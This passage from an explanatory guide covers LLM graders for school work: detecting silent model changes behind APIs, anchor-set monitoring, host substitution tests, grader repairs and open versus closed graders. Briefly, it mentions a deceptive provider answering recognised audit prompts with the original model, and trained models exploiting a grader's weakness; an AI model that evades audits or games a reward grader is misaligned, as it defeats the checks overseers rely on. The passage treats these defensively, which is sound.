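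Faults in 2025 did affect the API. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September of that year, describes three that overlapped in August and September:

- **Misrouted requests.** From 5 August, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change on 29 August sent more traffic to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour.
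- **Corrupted output.** From 25 August, a faulty setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, or obvious syntax errors into code.
- **Lost words.** An update to the software that picks each next word exposed a compiler bug, which sometimes discarded the most probable choice. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

The last fault would be especially harmful in a grader. If a model gives "Fail" a probability of 90% and the software discards that option, the grader will probably return "Pass".

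Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline because they were noisy and because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake in a long answer, which a grader that replies with one word can't do. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the failed conversations. Users began to complain in early August, but their reports looked like ordinary variation at first. Late in the month, the number and persistence of the complaints led Anthropic to investigate. The reports remained confusing because each fault had different symptoms and affected different platforms. On Amazon Bedrock, for example, misrouting never exceeded 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

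OpenAI reported another such fault on 27 October 2026, in a status page incident titled *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) that listed three of its API services as affected. The first notice gave no cause. A school that stores the time of each verdict can at least find the ones it received during an incident like this.

Providers rarely confirm that they have changed a model behind an API, so it is hard to know how often this happens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider, and recorded the probabilities of possible first words in the reply. Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year of observation, and 34 of these were in open-weight models run by hosting companies. The researchers asked four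 companies about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't answer, and two said they couldn't share details.

They found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, although `system_fingerprint`, a label OpenAI attached to its replies, suggested constant change. The label was meant to identify the configuration behind a reply. Ristea and Mavroudis sent identical requests to six OpenAI model names for two months in spring 2026 and collected 69,600 labels. Each name, even those of dated snapshots, returned between 37 and 223 different values, and no value accounted for more than 18.8% of a name's replies. Most of these differences probably had little effect on the output, so the label would be useless for detecting changes in a model's behavior. OpenAI has deprecated it and leaves it out of its newer Responses API.

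### Scoring an anchor set on a schedule

Users can check for changes that matter to them by having the grader score the same work repeatedly.

1. **Choose the anchors.** The labelled set that the school keeps for comparing grader versions is a good start.
2. **Keep them out of prompts and tuning.** If an anchor appears in the prompt as an example, or the school adjusts the rubric until the anchors come out right, their scores no longer represent those of other work.
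3. **Score them twice at the start.** The differences between the two rounds show how much the scores vary when nothing has changed.
4. **Score them again on a schedule.** The prompt, settings and parser must stay the same. Mixing the anchors with ordinary work sends them to the provider at the same times as the work they represent.
5. **Compare item by item.** Subtract each anchor's old score from its new one and test whether the average difference could be chance.

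Detecting a change requires only the grader's earlier scores. Human labels become necessary afterwards, to show whether the new scores are better or worse.

Suppose the school scores essays out of 1,000, and the differences between old and new scores have an SD of 70 points. The test statistic is

t = average difference / (70 / √number of anchors)

With 20 anchors, the denominator is 15.7 points. A shift of 133 points gives a t of 8.5, which chance would almost never produce, but a shift of 19 points gives only 1.2. With 100 anchors, the denominator falls to 7 points, and the 19-point shift gives a t of 2.7, above the usual threshold of about 2. The school's observed shift will vary around the true one, so the last column below gives the chance that a true 19-point shift produces a t above the threshold.

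| Anchors | Smallest observed shift that counts as a change (5% test) | Chance of detecting a true shift of 19 points |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33 points | 21% |
| 50 | 20 points | 47% |
| 100 | 14 points | 77% |
| 200 | 10 points | 97% |

These small samples are enough only because the essays are the same each time. If the school compared this month's essays with last month's, differences between the essays would obscure the shift. The variances in Sunkavalli's audit imply an SD of about 140 points between essays for a single grader. With that much variation, the school would need about 850 essays from each month to have an 80% chance of detecting a 19-point shift.

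Sunkavalli tested the same method on the audit's five version changes, averaging three calls per essay. With 20 essays, the method detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time. With 100 essays, it detected the 19-point shift 99% of the time. The SD of the differences ranged from 47 to 104 points across the five changes, and the 99% figure would fit an SD near the bottom of that range. A larger SD makes shifts harder to detect, so a school should measure its own before choosing the number of anchors. Monitoring agreement with human labels was less efficient. With 20 essays, a test based on weighted kappa detected the 133-point shift only 77% of the time, and it didn't show the shift's direction or size.

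The audit also included repeated identity checks, in which every grader scored the same 12 essays at temperature 0 at the start of data collection, at a break between days and at the end. The only problem they caught was the provider's withdrawal of Claude Sonnet 4, which made all 12 requests fail. An ordinary grading request would have revealed that too, so the audit doesn't show how well rescoring 12 essays would detect a silent change. Sonnet 4's only successful check came 2.8 minutes before its last call on the Portuguese essays, so no check confirmed that the model had been the same when grading began. Checks should be run before and after any important batch.

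### Why frequent testing raises false alarms

A school that tests its anchors in each of 40 school weeks, with a 5% false-alarm rate per test, should expect two false alarms a year even if the grader never changes. Dividing the 5% among the 40 tests keeps the chance of any false alarm in the year below 5%, but each test then needs much stronger evidence to flag a change. The school would need about 225 anchors instead of about 106 for an 80% chance of detecting the 19-point shift in a given week.

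Testing after every new score makes false alarms even more likely. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, simulated the usual practice of testing the most recent scores against the old average each time a score arrives. This method raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing changed, and in 67% on a second dataset. In runs where the grader did change, 16 of 60 alarms came before the change.

Li's alternative keeps a running total of evidence that a user can check at any time. It works like a series of bets against the claim that the grader is unchanged. The total starts at 1, and each new anchor score multiplies it:

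new total = old total × (1 + bet × (usual gap − new gap))

The gap is the grader's score minus the human label, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The usual gap is the average gap over all the anchors before monitoring began. This version tests whether the grader has become stricter, and a second total with the sign reversed tests whether it has become more lenient. The size of the bet may depend on earlier scores but not on the new one, so if the grader hasn't changed, the multiplier averages 1 and the total doesn't tend to grow.

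Ville's inequality then limits false alarms. If a total starts at 1, never becomes negative and doesn't grow on average, it has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however often someone checks it. Li tracked five criteria in both directions, making ten totals, so an alarm threshold of 100 kept the overall chance of a false alarm to at most 10%.

Suppose the usual gap is 0.50, the grader becomes stricter and the gap falls to 0.44, and the bet is 1. Each anchor score then multiplies the total by 1.06 on average. If every score multiplied it by exactly 1.06, the total would pass 100 after 80 scores. Real scores vary, so the total sometimes falls and may take longer to reach 100.

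### Telling a changed grader from a changed product

When a company uses a grader to monitor a product such as the school's AI tutor, lower scores may mean that the tutor has become worse or that the grader has become stricter. Li calculates two sets of totals to tell which has happened.

One set is used to detect a fall in the product's scores. An inexpensive grader scores every item, a stronger one scores a random sample, and the method combines their scores much as prediction-powered inference does. It keeps a separate total for each topic because a single total across topics never detected a mild decline confined to one of them. The other set uses only the anchors, which are old work with fixed labels that the stronger grader keeps re-scoring. The tutor can't affect this work, so only a change in the grader should move its scores.

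A rule then compares the times of the alarms. A stricter grader also lowers the product's scores, so the product alarm may come first. The rule therefore attributes the change to the product only after a set number of items.

| Product alarm | Anchor alarm | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No change detected |
| Yes | None by the end of the waiting period | The product changed |
| Yes | Before the product alarm, or within the waiting period after it | The grader changed |
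| No | Yes | The grader changed |

Li tested the method on runs of 1,200 chatbot answers, with a grader change after the first 300. The main setup had 200 anchors and re-scored one after every fifth answer. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the stronger grader, the anchors detected the swap in 60 of 60 runs, typically about 500 answers later. On a second dataset, of text summaries, they detected it in 50 of 60 runs. With 50 anchors and one re-scored after every twentieth item, they detected it in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

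The rule never attributed this swap to the product, partly because the new grader was more lenient and the product monitor detects only falling scores. Li therefore also gave the original grader a stricter prompt, which lowered most scores. The rule correctly identified the grader as the cause in 91 of 120 runs with a waiting period of 50 answers, and in 110 with a waiting period of 300. With the longer wait, it was correct in every run on the summaries, where the prompt lowered scores more.

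In half of those 120 runs, the product had also become worse. The rule still reports only a changed grader, and Li counts that as correct because a changed grader makes the product alarm unreliable. A school that gets this result needs to check the tutor again after it has dealt with the grader. The product monitor also missed some real declines. When only the product became worse, the rule identified the decline in 41 of 60 runs on the chatbot answers and 56 of 60 on the summaries.

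The main setup cost about 64% as much as having the stronger grader score every item. The longer waiting period raised this to between 68% and 71% on the chatbot answers. A version that cost 21% as much missed most declines in the product. At Li's prices, scoring all 1,200 answers with the stronger grader would cost less than two dollars, so a small user could do that and drop the inexpensive grader. Labelling 200 anchors would probably cost more than the scoring.

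### Changes that anchors miss

Anchor labels go out of date when the grading standard changes. If the teachers decide that a bare "$75" no longer earns a pass, the school can still use the anchors to detect that the grader changed, but it can't use the old labels to tell whether the grader improved. Li recommends relabelling the anchors periodically.

Checking a grader on new kinds of work requires a fresh sample. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a service that each week draws about 300 newly written explanations, with extra ones for recently added titles, and has at least three people rate them. The service retunes the grader if its results fall outside the spread among the human raters, which never happened during a large online trial. This takes far more human effort than re-scoring anchors, but it covers work that didn't exist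 when the anchors were chosen.

A new model's training data may also include the anchors and their published scores. The model could then reproduce those scores while grading other work differently. Sunkavalli looked for such memorisation by giving graders the first 150 words of public essays and checking whether they continued with the original text. None of the 22 combinations of grader and essay collection showed signs of it, but Sunkavalli calls this a weak test. Unpublished work from the school's own pupils makes safer anchors.

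Changes that affect only some requests are the hardest to detect. Suppose a routing fault like Anthropic's takes 200 points off every essay it touches. If it affects 0.8% of requests, the average falls by 1.6 points, and a school would almost certainly miss the drop even with 200 anchors. If it affects 16%, the average falls by 32 points, and the school could usually detect the drop with 100 anchors, but only if it scored them while the fault was that widespread. A change can also be confined to a topic or language that the anchors don't include. Li's anchor totals combine all topics, which makes them less sensitive to a change in one.

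### Checking which model an API serves

A more sensitive kind of test looks for any change in the model, whether or not it affects grades. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use prompts for which two possible first words of the reply are almost tied. The chance of the first of them is

1 / (1 + e^(−lead / temperature))

where the lead is the difference between the model's internal scores for the two words. With no lead the chance is 50%. Suppose a small change in the weights gives one word a lead of 0.01. At temperature 1 its chance rises only to 50.2%, but at temperature 0.001 it rises to 99.995%. A model that used to alternate between two words now always gives the same one.

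To find such prompts, the researchers sent very short random inputs three times each at temperature 0 and kept those that produced different replies. They then monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days, taking three samples a day of up to five prompts. Eight endpoints showed lasting changes. The hosting company Together AI had announced one of these in its changelog, saying it was redirecting requests for a Mistral model to a different model twice the size. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents per endpoint per year.

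The method uses only text, so in principle it works on closed models, but it requires a temperature setting and a view of the first word the model generates. It failed on two endpoints where the provider hid the model's reasoning. GPT-6.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 no longer accept a temperature, so the method probably can't monitor them either. Tracking probabilities, as in the hourly test with the letter "x", is impossible on GPT-6.2 for a similar reason.

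Other tests, such as the one in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), compare an API's replies with those of an authentic copy of the model. These tests can't check a closed grader, because nobody outside the company has a copy, but they can help a school that rents an open-weight grader from a hosting company. Replies can also differ because an honest host uses a different temperature, repetition penalty or hidden instructions. *API-TAIL* (2026) measures how improbable each reply is under the authentic model, adjusts for a shift that affects all the replies, and counts the replies that remain improbable.

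With 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents in API charges, *API-TAIL* usually detected a host that secretly answered 10% of requests with another model. Its detection rate was at least 69% in 13 of 16 test settings, and it wrongly flagged honest hosts at most 7% of the time. It was much weaker when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, which a grader's user might well encounter. In tests on replies from the developer's own platform under default settings, it never detected a 10% share of the older release and detected a 25% share only 7% of the time.

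A deceptive provider could also recognise the test prompts and answer them with the original model. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a stronger safeguard, in which the provider runs the model on secure hardware that signs each reply together with a record of the exact configuration. A user could then verify that two verdicts came from the same system without seeing its weights. This would require the provider's cooperation, and the infrastructure for doing it at commercial scale doesn't yet exist.

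## Correcting a grader without its weights, or replacing it with an open one

Suppose an audit of the school's closed grader finds 20 wrongful passes, 15 of them fluent answers that reach a wrong price, like the $80 coat answer. The school can't retrain the model, but it can change what the model receives and what happens to its verdicts. There are seven main ways to do this.

| Repair | Errors it can reach | Main cost | How it fails |
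|---|---|---|---|
| Clarify the rubric | Misreadings of a vague rule | A teacher's time | The new wording settles the rule the wrong way |
| Add corrected examples | Mistakes that resemble the examples | Longer prompts | The examples don't fit the new work |
| Split the judgement | One impression colouring every criterion | One call per criterion | The combined result weights the criteria badly |
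| Supply a reference answer | Mistakes about what the right answer is | Someone must write and check it | The grader rejects valid alternatives |
| Move a check into code | Exact properties, such as a number | Programming | Few criteria qualify, and unusual formats confuse the program |
| Fit a correcting model | Errors that follow something measurable | Human labels | It overfits, or goes out of date with the grader |
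| Send doubtful cases to people | Errors that come with a warning sign | Staff time | Confident mistakes never reach anyone |

### Clearer rules and corrected examples

The coat rubric already requires the right final price, so rewording that part would probably do little to improve how the grader scores fluent wrong answers. Its other condition, that the working supports the price, is vaguer. Teachers may differ over whether a bare line of arithmetic is enough, and a clearer rule would help the grader score those answers.

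Disagreement between graders doesn't show what the rule should mean, though, so someone has to decide. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) split the rubrics of three benchmarks into 75 criteria and had five graders from three companies apply them. One of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, then rewrote the criteria the graders disagreed on most, without seeing any human labels. On news summaries, agreement among the graders rose from 0.577 to 0.646, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. Rewriting an equal number of other criteria barely affected agreement among the graders and brought them slightly closer to the experts, though that difference could be due to chance. On medical conversations and chatbot dialogue, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

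The rewriting model had evidently picked one reading of each vague criterion and got the graders to adopt it, but it had no information about whether the experts shared that reading. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find the vague criteria, then clarifying them with a small set of human labels or the original instructions to labellers. Human data can also show which criteria to keep. In *PReMISE* (2026), selecting criteria by how well they matched human preferences raised the graders' average accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%.

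Graders easily reverse some rules that people find clear. Han and Kim tested a criterion that a reply meets only if it does not ask the user for more information. Given a reply containing only questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly wrote that it failed, then returned a pass. GPT-6 Luna, at its lowest reasoning setting, also passed it. It would be safer to ask the grader whether the reply requests information and have software convert "yes" to a fail.

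Corrected examples may do more to fix the coat error, because they show the grader the kind of answer it misjudges. The school could add the $80 answer with the verdict "fail" and an equally fluent correct answer with the verdict "pass". Without the second example, the grader might start failing fluent answers.

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of giving graders examples on three sets of school essays. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two sets of scores put every pair of essays in the same order. Adding context and three scored essays (one strong, one middling and one weak) raised GPT-4o's agreement with human scores on all 13 criteria, by 0.01 to 0.11. With Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, the same additions significantly raised agreement on two criteria and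 lowered it on three. The examples also have to match the task. When GPT-4o checked whether chatbot answers followed instructions, examples taken from other instructions barely changed its agreement (0.464 to 0.471).

### Splitting one judgement into several

When a grader gives several sub-scores in one reply, its overall impression of the essay may influence all of them, which educational researchers call the halo effect. Sunkavalli measured it as the correlation that remains between an essay's sub-scores after a statistical model accounts for the essay's quality, the grader's severity and the difficulty of each criterion. When six inexpensive graders scored 125 of the Brazilian essays with a separate call for each of the exam's five criteria, the median halo fell from .31 to .16, and five of the six graders improved.

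This exploratory test, added after the planned analysis, measured only the halo, not whether the sub-scores came closer to human marks. Trained people show the effect too. When Sunkavalli compared graders and human raters on the same English essays, no grader had a stronger halo than the more affected of the two raters. At the audit's average price, five calls per essay would cost about 2 cents instead of 0.4, a small price for a school that gives pupils separate marks for, say, argument and grammar.

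Huynh and colleagues compared both single and separate calls with human ratings, and most of the significant differences favoured separate calls. The largest was on the instruction-following task, where GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.167 when it answered all the yes-or-no questions in one call and 0.464 when it answered them one at a time. In a single call, it said "yes" far too often. But a single overall score agreed with people even better, at 0.536. The comparison isn't exact, because that score was checked against people's overall scores rather than their yes-or-no answers, but it shows that splitting a judgement doesn't guarantee better agreement.

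The rule for combining the answers can also introduce errors. Suppose the school asks whether the price is $75 and whether each step follows, and passes an answer only if both replies are "yes". If the grader wrongly approves a particular fluent answer 10% of the time on the first question and 40% on the second, and the two errors are independent, it passes that answer only 4% of the time. But the rule also fails more good answers. If each question has a sensitivity of 95%, the combined sensitivity is 0.95 × 0.95, or 90%, and with five such questions it would be 77%. Scoring by the share of "yes" replies avoids this but gives trivial and essential requirements equal weight.

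### Reference answers and code

If the prompt includes a reference answer, the grader no longer has to solve the problem itself. In the early test on maths questions, this greatly reduced the number of wrong answers GPT-4 passed. The school can simply put "$75" in the prompt, but writing references for hundreds of questions takes more work, and an error in one will affect the grading of every answer to that question. For essays, a single reference answer may lead the grader to mark down good essays that take another approach.

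For the coat question, code is better still. A short program can find the pupil's final price and compare it with 75. It gives the same result every time, and fluent prose has no effect on it. The program needs to recognise "75 dollars" and "seventy-five". It can't judge the working, so the grader would still do that.

Few criteria for open-ended writing can be moved into code. Han and Kim planned to move any of their 75 criteria that a program could check, but moved none. Their four programs checked only for repetition, cut-off endings, formatting flaws and overlap with a source text, so a larger collection might have covered a few. Code is also useful for checking the grader's replies. In the same study, Google's batch service did not apply the required reply format to any of the 20 test requests that used one API field, but applied it to all 20 that used another.

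### Repairs after the verdict

A correcting model takes the grader's output and predicts what a person would have given. It differs from the correction of totals in that it changes individual scores, and it can use more than the score itself:

predicted human score = a + b × grader's score + c × length of the essay

The school estimates a, b and c from essays that have both kinds of score. If the grader overrates long essays, c will be negative and the correction will remove most of the effect. But the model gives the same prediction for a false coat answer and a true one if both earned "pass" and have the same length.

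Using more features also requires more labelled essays. Fitting p numbers to n labelled essays raises the typical error on new essays by a factor of at least about √(1 + p/n). Fitting ten numbers to 30 essays would raise the error by at least about 15%, so the extra features would have to reduce it by more than that to be worthwhile. The same problem made the most flexible correction in Sunkavalli's audit do worse than a simpler one. The school would also have to refit the model whenever the grader changed.

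People can correct errors that a formula can't, if they review the right cases. Suppose the grader marks 10,000 answers and gets 600 wrong. A teacher re-marks the 1,000 most doubtful ones and finds that the grader got 30% of them wrong. That corrects 300 errors, half of the total, in about 17 hours at a minute per answer. The other 300 errors are among the 9,000 answers the teacher didn't check, so the teacher should also re-mark a random sample of those.

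Doubtful cases are harder to find when a closed grader hides its token probabilities. Repeated calls may all return the same wrong pass, as they would for the coat answer. Better warning signs come from outside the grader, such as a second model that disagrees or a program that finds "$80" in an answer the grader has passed. A score near the pass mark also warrants a second look, because a small error there changes the result.

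### Revising a rubric from human scores

A language model can also revise the rubric itself, using cases where people disagreed with the grader. In *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise*, Harada, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) tried this with five models. In each of ten rounds, the model scored ten essays and explained its scores. Given those explanations and the human scores, it then wrote a new rubric. The new rubric replaced the old one only if it improved agreement with human scores on 100 other essays. A final set of essays was held out from the whole process.

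The table shows agreement on the final set, measured by weighted kappa, for three starting rubrics. The shortest was a single sentence telling the grader to rate the response's content on the given scale.

| Starting rubric | School essays, before and after | TOEFL essays, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Official rubric | 0.26 to 0.46 | 0.58 to 0.56 |
| Simplified version | 0.33 to 0.41 | 0.59 to 0.58 |
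| One sentence | 0.17 to 0.48 | 0.57 to 0.64 |

Revising the rubric helped four of the five models on the school essays, with a largest gain of 0.47, but only two on the TOEFL essays. Rubrics revised from a single sentence did better than those revised from the official text, so a long official rubric may not be the best place to start. For one of the models, nine runs and their tests cost about $25, not counting the 200 human scores that each revision needed.

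Scores in two of the TOEFL rows fell slightly, even though the procedure accepted only revisions that scored better on the 100 essays used for selection. The drops are small enough to be chance, but they show that an improvement on those essays may not carry over to new ones.

### How revision overfits the audit sample

Repeated revision fits a rubric to quirks of the labelled sample. The revised rubrics in Harada and colleagues' study contained rules of the form "if X is observed, assign score s". For the coat question, such a rule might fail any answer that contains the phrase "changes cancel". It would catch all 15 fluent wrong answers in the audit sample, but next term it would also fail a pupil who correctly writes that nobody should think the changes cancel.

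Overfitting can happen even if no single revision contains a bad rule. When someone tries many revisions and keeps the one with the highest score, they partly select for luck. If K revisions are equally good, the winner's accuracy will look too high by about

c × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) × (1 − correlation) / n)

where n is the number of labelled answers, the correlation is between the revisions' errors, and c grows with the number of revisions (1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten, 2.25 for fifty). With ten revisions that are all 90% accurate, 100 answers and a correlation of 0.7, the winner will appear to be about 92.5% accurate. The school would see a gain of 2.5 points where there was none.

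The remedy is to keep three separate sets of labelled answers.

1. **Divide the sample before reading it.** All versions of one answer, and all answers copied from the same source, belong in the same set. Han and Kim kept all summaries of the same article together for this reason.
2. **Revise on the first set.** The teacher reads the errors, groups them by cause and writes a few candidate repairs. Before changing anything, she rechecks the labels behind each repair, because one wrong label can remove a correct rule from a prompt.
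3. **Choose on the second set.** Every candidate, including the current prompt, grades the same answers. The school compares sensitivity as well as specificity, so that a prompt doesn't win by failing more of everything. Nobody reads the individual errors in this set, since that would turn it into material for revision.
4. **Fix the standard for acceptance.** The school writes down how much better the winner must be, and which errors must not become more common.
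5. **Open the third set once.** The old prompt and the winner both grade it. If the winner meets the standard, it goes into use, and these are the figures to report.
6. **Replace the third set after a failure.** Its answers can join the first set, but another attempt needs newly labelled answers for its final check.

The third set has to contain enough examples of the error. If the coat error affects 2% of verdicts, a perfect repair would change about 4 verdicts in a random set of 200. Even if all four changes were improvements, chance alone would produce a result that one-sided one time in eight. Six out of six would be convincing by the usual standard, but that takes about 300 answers. Including extra fluent wrong answers, along with fluent right ones, and reweighting the results needs fewer answers. Harada and colleagues used 100 essays each for revising and choosing, and 179 or 1,100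 for the final test.

### Prometheus and the first open graders

None of these repairs changes the tendency in the weights. Since 2023, researchers have tried to replace closed graders with models that users can keep and retrain. In *PROMETHEUS*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) raised three objections to using GPT-4 as a grader. Outsiders could not study or improve it, and fair evaluation came under a company's control. Its versions changed without users' consent, which made results hard to reproduce. It was also expensive, costing over $2,000 to grade 16 models on 1,000 tasks each.

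Price matters much less now. That estimate comes to about 12.5 cents per verdict, while Han and Kim paid about 0.18 cents in 2026, partly because they used batch processing and mostly requested bare scores. The objection about versions has held up better, as users of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have found.

The team trained Prometheus on data generated by GPT-4, the model it was meant to replace. They wrote 50 rubrics and had GPT-4 expand them to 1,000, then write 20 tasks for each. For every task, GPT-4 wrote five answers, one intended to deserve each score from 1 to 5, and feedback justifying each score. The team then trained Llama 2 models with up to 13 billion parameters to write the feedback and score when given a task, an answer, a rubric and a reference answer. On 45 rubrics, the 13-billion-parameter model's scores correlated with human scores at 0.897, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4's.

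Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *PROMETHEUS 2*, added the ability to choose between two answers. They trained one copy of a model to give scores and another to state preferences, then merged the two sets of weights. The simplest way to do this is a weighted average:

merged weights = α × scoring weights + (1 − α) × preference weights

The merged grader did better than one trained on both tasks together. It was also much stronger on familiar material. On a test built the same way as its training data, the larger Prometheus 2's scores had a correlation of 0.898 with GPT-4's. On FLASK, a separate test with human scores, its correlation with the human scores was 0.555, compared with 0.679 for a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 0.449 for the original Prometheus.

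### Where fine-tuned graders fail

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024; final version 2025) tried four fine-tuned graders (JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus) on one another's tests. JudgeLM was 82.4% accurate on its own test, close to GPT-4's 84.2%, but only 68.2% accurate on PandaLM's, where GPT-4 scored 75.8%. Prometheus, which was trained only to score single answers, chose the right answer in 24.6% of JudgeLM's comparisons. Having it score the two answers separately raised this to 54.2%.

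These graders did worst on cases like the fluent coat answer. Four adversarial sets paired a correct answer with a wrong one that was more polished. GPT-4 chose the correct answer 64% to 77% of the time, while the fine-tuned graders chose it only 17% to 47% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

Changing the prompt didn't help much either. When Huang and colleagues told JudgeLM and PandaLM to reason before answering, both kept to their usual output format. Auto-J and Prometheus judged factual accuracy and toxicity about as well with their original prompts as with prompts written for those tasks. A much smaller classifier, trained on the same data, matched the fine-tuned graders on most of their own tests. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning had turned general models into classifiers for one task. A school that fine-tunes a grader on arithmetic may therefore no longer be able to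 correct it with a better rubric.

These were models of 7 to 13 billion parameters from 2023, and stronger open models now make good graders without special training. In the essay study by Huynh and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B agreed with human overall scores more closely than GPT-4o did on all three essay sets when both used the full prompts (0.576 against 0.437 on the first, with smaller gaps on the others). *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) used GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to check whether reasoning met 664 rubric items. The model matched labels from two of the researchers on 89.3% of the items, with a kappa of 0.76. For most users, a general open model with a good prompt is probably a better starting point than a small specialised grader.

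Fine-tuning can still repair a known weakness if the examples target it. Zhou and colleagues trained graders on pairs in which the worse answer had a tempting but irrelevant trait, such as extra length or a confident tone. This reduced the biases and largely preserved the graders' general ability. To correct the coat error, the school would write fluent wrong answers and pair them with plainer correct ones. It should also test the retrained grader on other subjects, because earlier fine-tuned graders transferred poorly.

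### Preferences inherited from a closed teacher

Training an open grader on a closed model's verdicts is cheaper than paying people to label thousands of answers, but the open grader also learns the closed model's preferences. In *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on GPT-4's verdicts and explanations. When the trained model compared GPT-4's answers with those of other models, it chose GPT-4's answer 75.3% of the time, whereas people had chosen it 62.8% of the time. A grader trained on GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts on the same answers chose GPT-4's answer 66.5% of the time.

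In a harder test, graders chose between deliberately flawed answers written by GPT-4 and better answers written by other models. GPT-4's student chose the better answer only 18.2% of the time, compared with 26.9% for GPT-3.5's student and 32.2% for Mistral before training. The flawed answers were designed to fool graders, so part of the failure has nothing to do with who wrote them. The difference between the two students is stronger evidence of an inherited preference than the low score alone.

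GPT-4's student still did worse on the flawed answers, at 18.0% against 23.0% for GPT-3.5's, when both students were trained only on examples where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had reached the same verdict. The students then differed only in the explanations they learned from. GPT-4's explanations tended to praise qualities typical of its own writing, such as depth and plentiful citations, and its student learned to reward them.

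The remedy uses a cheaper assistant model that doesn't share the teacher's preference. The assistant judges the same pairs as the teacher, and the researchers train an auxiliary model on the pairs where the two agree. They use this model to estimate how much better each winning answer is, and drop the pairs without a clear winner. The assistant then lists the serious flaws in both answers and rewrites the teacher's explanation to focus on them. The researchers train the student on the remaining pairs and their rewritten explanations.

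With GPT-3.5 as the assistant, the student chose GPT-4's answer 68.7% of the time, which removes about half of the excess over the human figure. Its accuracy on the broader set of human preferences rose slightly, from 70.0% to 71.5%. On the deliberately flawed answers it reached 39.1%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. All the experiments used GPT-4 as the teacher, so the size of the effect with other teachers is unknown. A school that trains a student should include human labels, and should always test the student for this bias before using it to compare its teacher with competing models.

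### Choosing an arrangement

An open grader can also do most of the work, with a closed one handling the rest. Huang and colleagues had JudgeLM grade everything, then sent GPT-4 the half of the cases where JudgeLM's token probabilities showed the least certainty. Average accuracy over four tests was 69.7% for JudgeLM alone, 77.5% for the combination and 78.9% for GPT-4 alone, so the combination came close to GPT-4 with half as many paid calls. The researchers also suggest sending the least certain cases to people, but did not test this.

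| | Closed grader | General open model | Fine-tuned open grader | Open and closed together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Often the best on hard, varied work | Close to closed models on some tasks | High on familiar work, unreliable elsewhere | Close to the closed grader's in the 2024 test |
| Stability | Until the provider retires the version | As long as the user keeps the files and software | The same | Either part can change the scores |
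| Cost | Often under a cent per verdict, no hardware | Hardware or hosting | Labels and training, then cheap verdicts | Fewer paid calls, more software |
| Repair | Prompts, checks and corrections around the model | All of these, and retraining | Mainly retraining | Both kinds, one for each part |

A school that marks a few thousand essays a year has little reason to buy hardware, because calls to a closed grader cost much less than the teachers' time needed to label an audit sample. The school can use whichever closed grader does best on the school's own labelled essays, keep its corrections in its own files, and retest when the grader's version changes. OpenAI is ending fine-tuning, so the school may be unable to retrain that grader later.

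An open model is the better choice when scores must stay comparable for years, as in a published benchmark or a study that follows pupils through school. A slightly less accurate grader that never changes is more useful there than a better one that the provider withdraws before the work ends. An open model is also better for work that must stay on the organization's own machines. Fine-tuning makes sense for large volumes of one stable task, such as checking millions of short answers against a fixed rubric, if enough human labels exist to train and test the grader.

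When a grader supplies training rewards, the developer can also retrain an open one once the trained model learns to exploit a weakness in it. A stronger closed grader can then occasionally check the open grader's scores. Human readers should check them too, because both graders may share the weakness.

Mixed arrangements need particular care when the scores are people's marks. If the closed grader is 30 points harsher than the open one, pupils lose 30 points because a program could not easily classify their essays and sent them to the closed grader. To prevent this, the school would have to calibrate both graders against the same human marks. Splitting the work by task avoids the problem because every pupil's answer goes through the same steps. For the coat question, a program can check the price, a grader can judge the working, and the teacher can read every answer where the two results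 conflict.

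## What to publish so that others can check the grader

Suppose a group of twelve schools uses one closed grader for all its arithmetic tests. The head of maths at one school, who had no part in setting up the grader, must decide whether to use November's test results to assign extra lessons. She has no time to audit the grader, so she depends on what the group publishes about it.

Researchers often leave out basic facts about their grader. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) criticise studies that name the grader only as "ChatGPT", with no version, or that omit settings and parts of the prompt. They offer 45 questions for anyone who uses a grader, from what the scores are for to how often someone will re-evaluate it. Following measurement theory, they hold that validity depends on how people interpret scores in a particular setting, so a good result in someone else's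 study isn't enough to show that a grader is valid in yours.

The record below covers what the head of maths most needs to know. The grader is invented, and the record contains one serious fault.

| Item | Question it answers | Entry on 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the scores | Which mistakes would do harm? | Pupils who fail get extra lessons; no effect on school reports |
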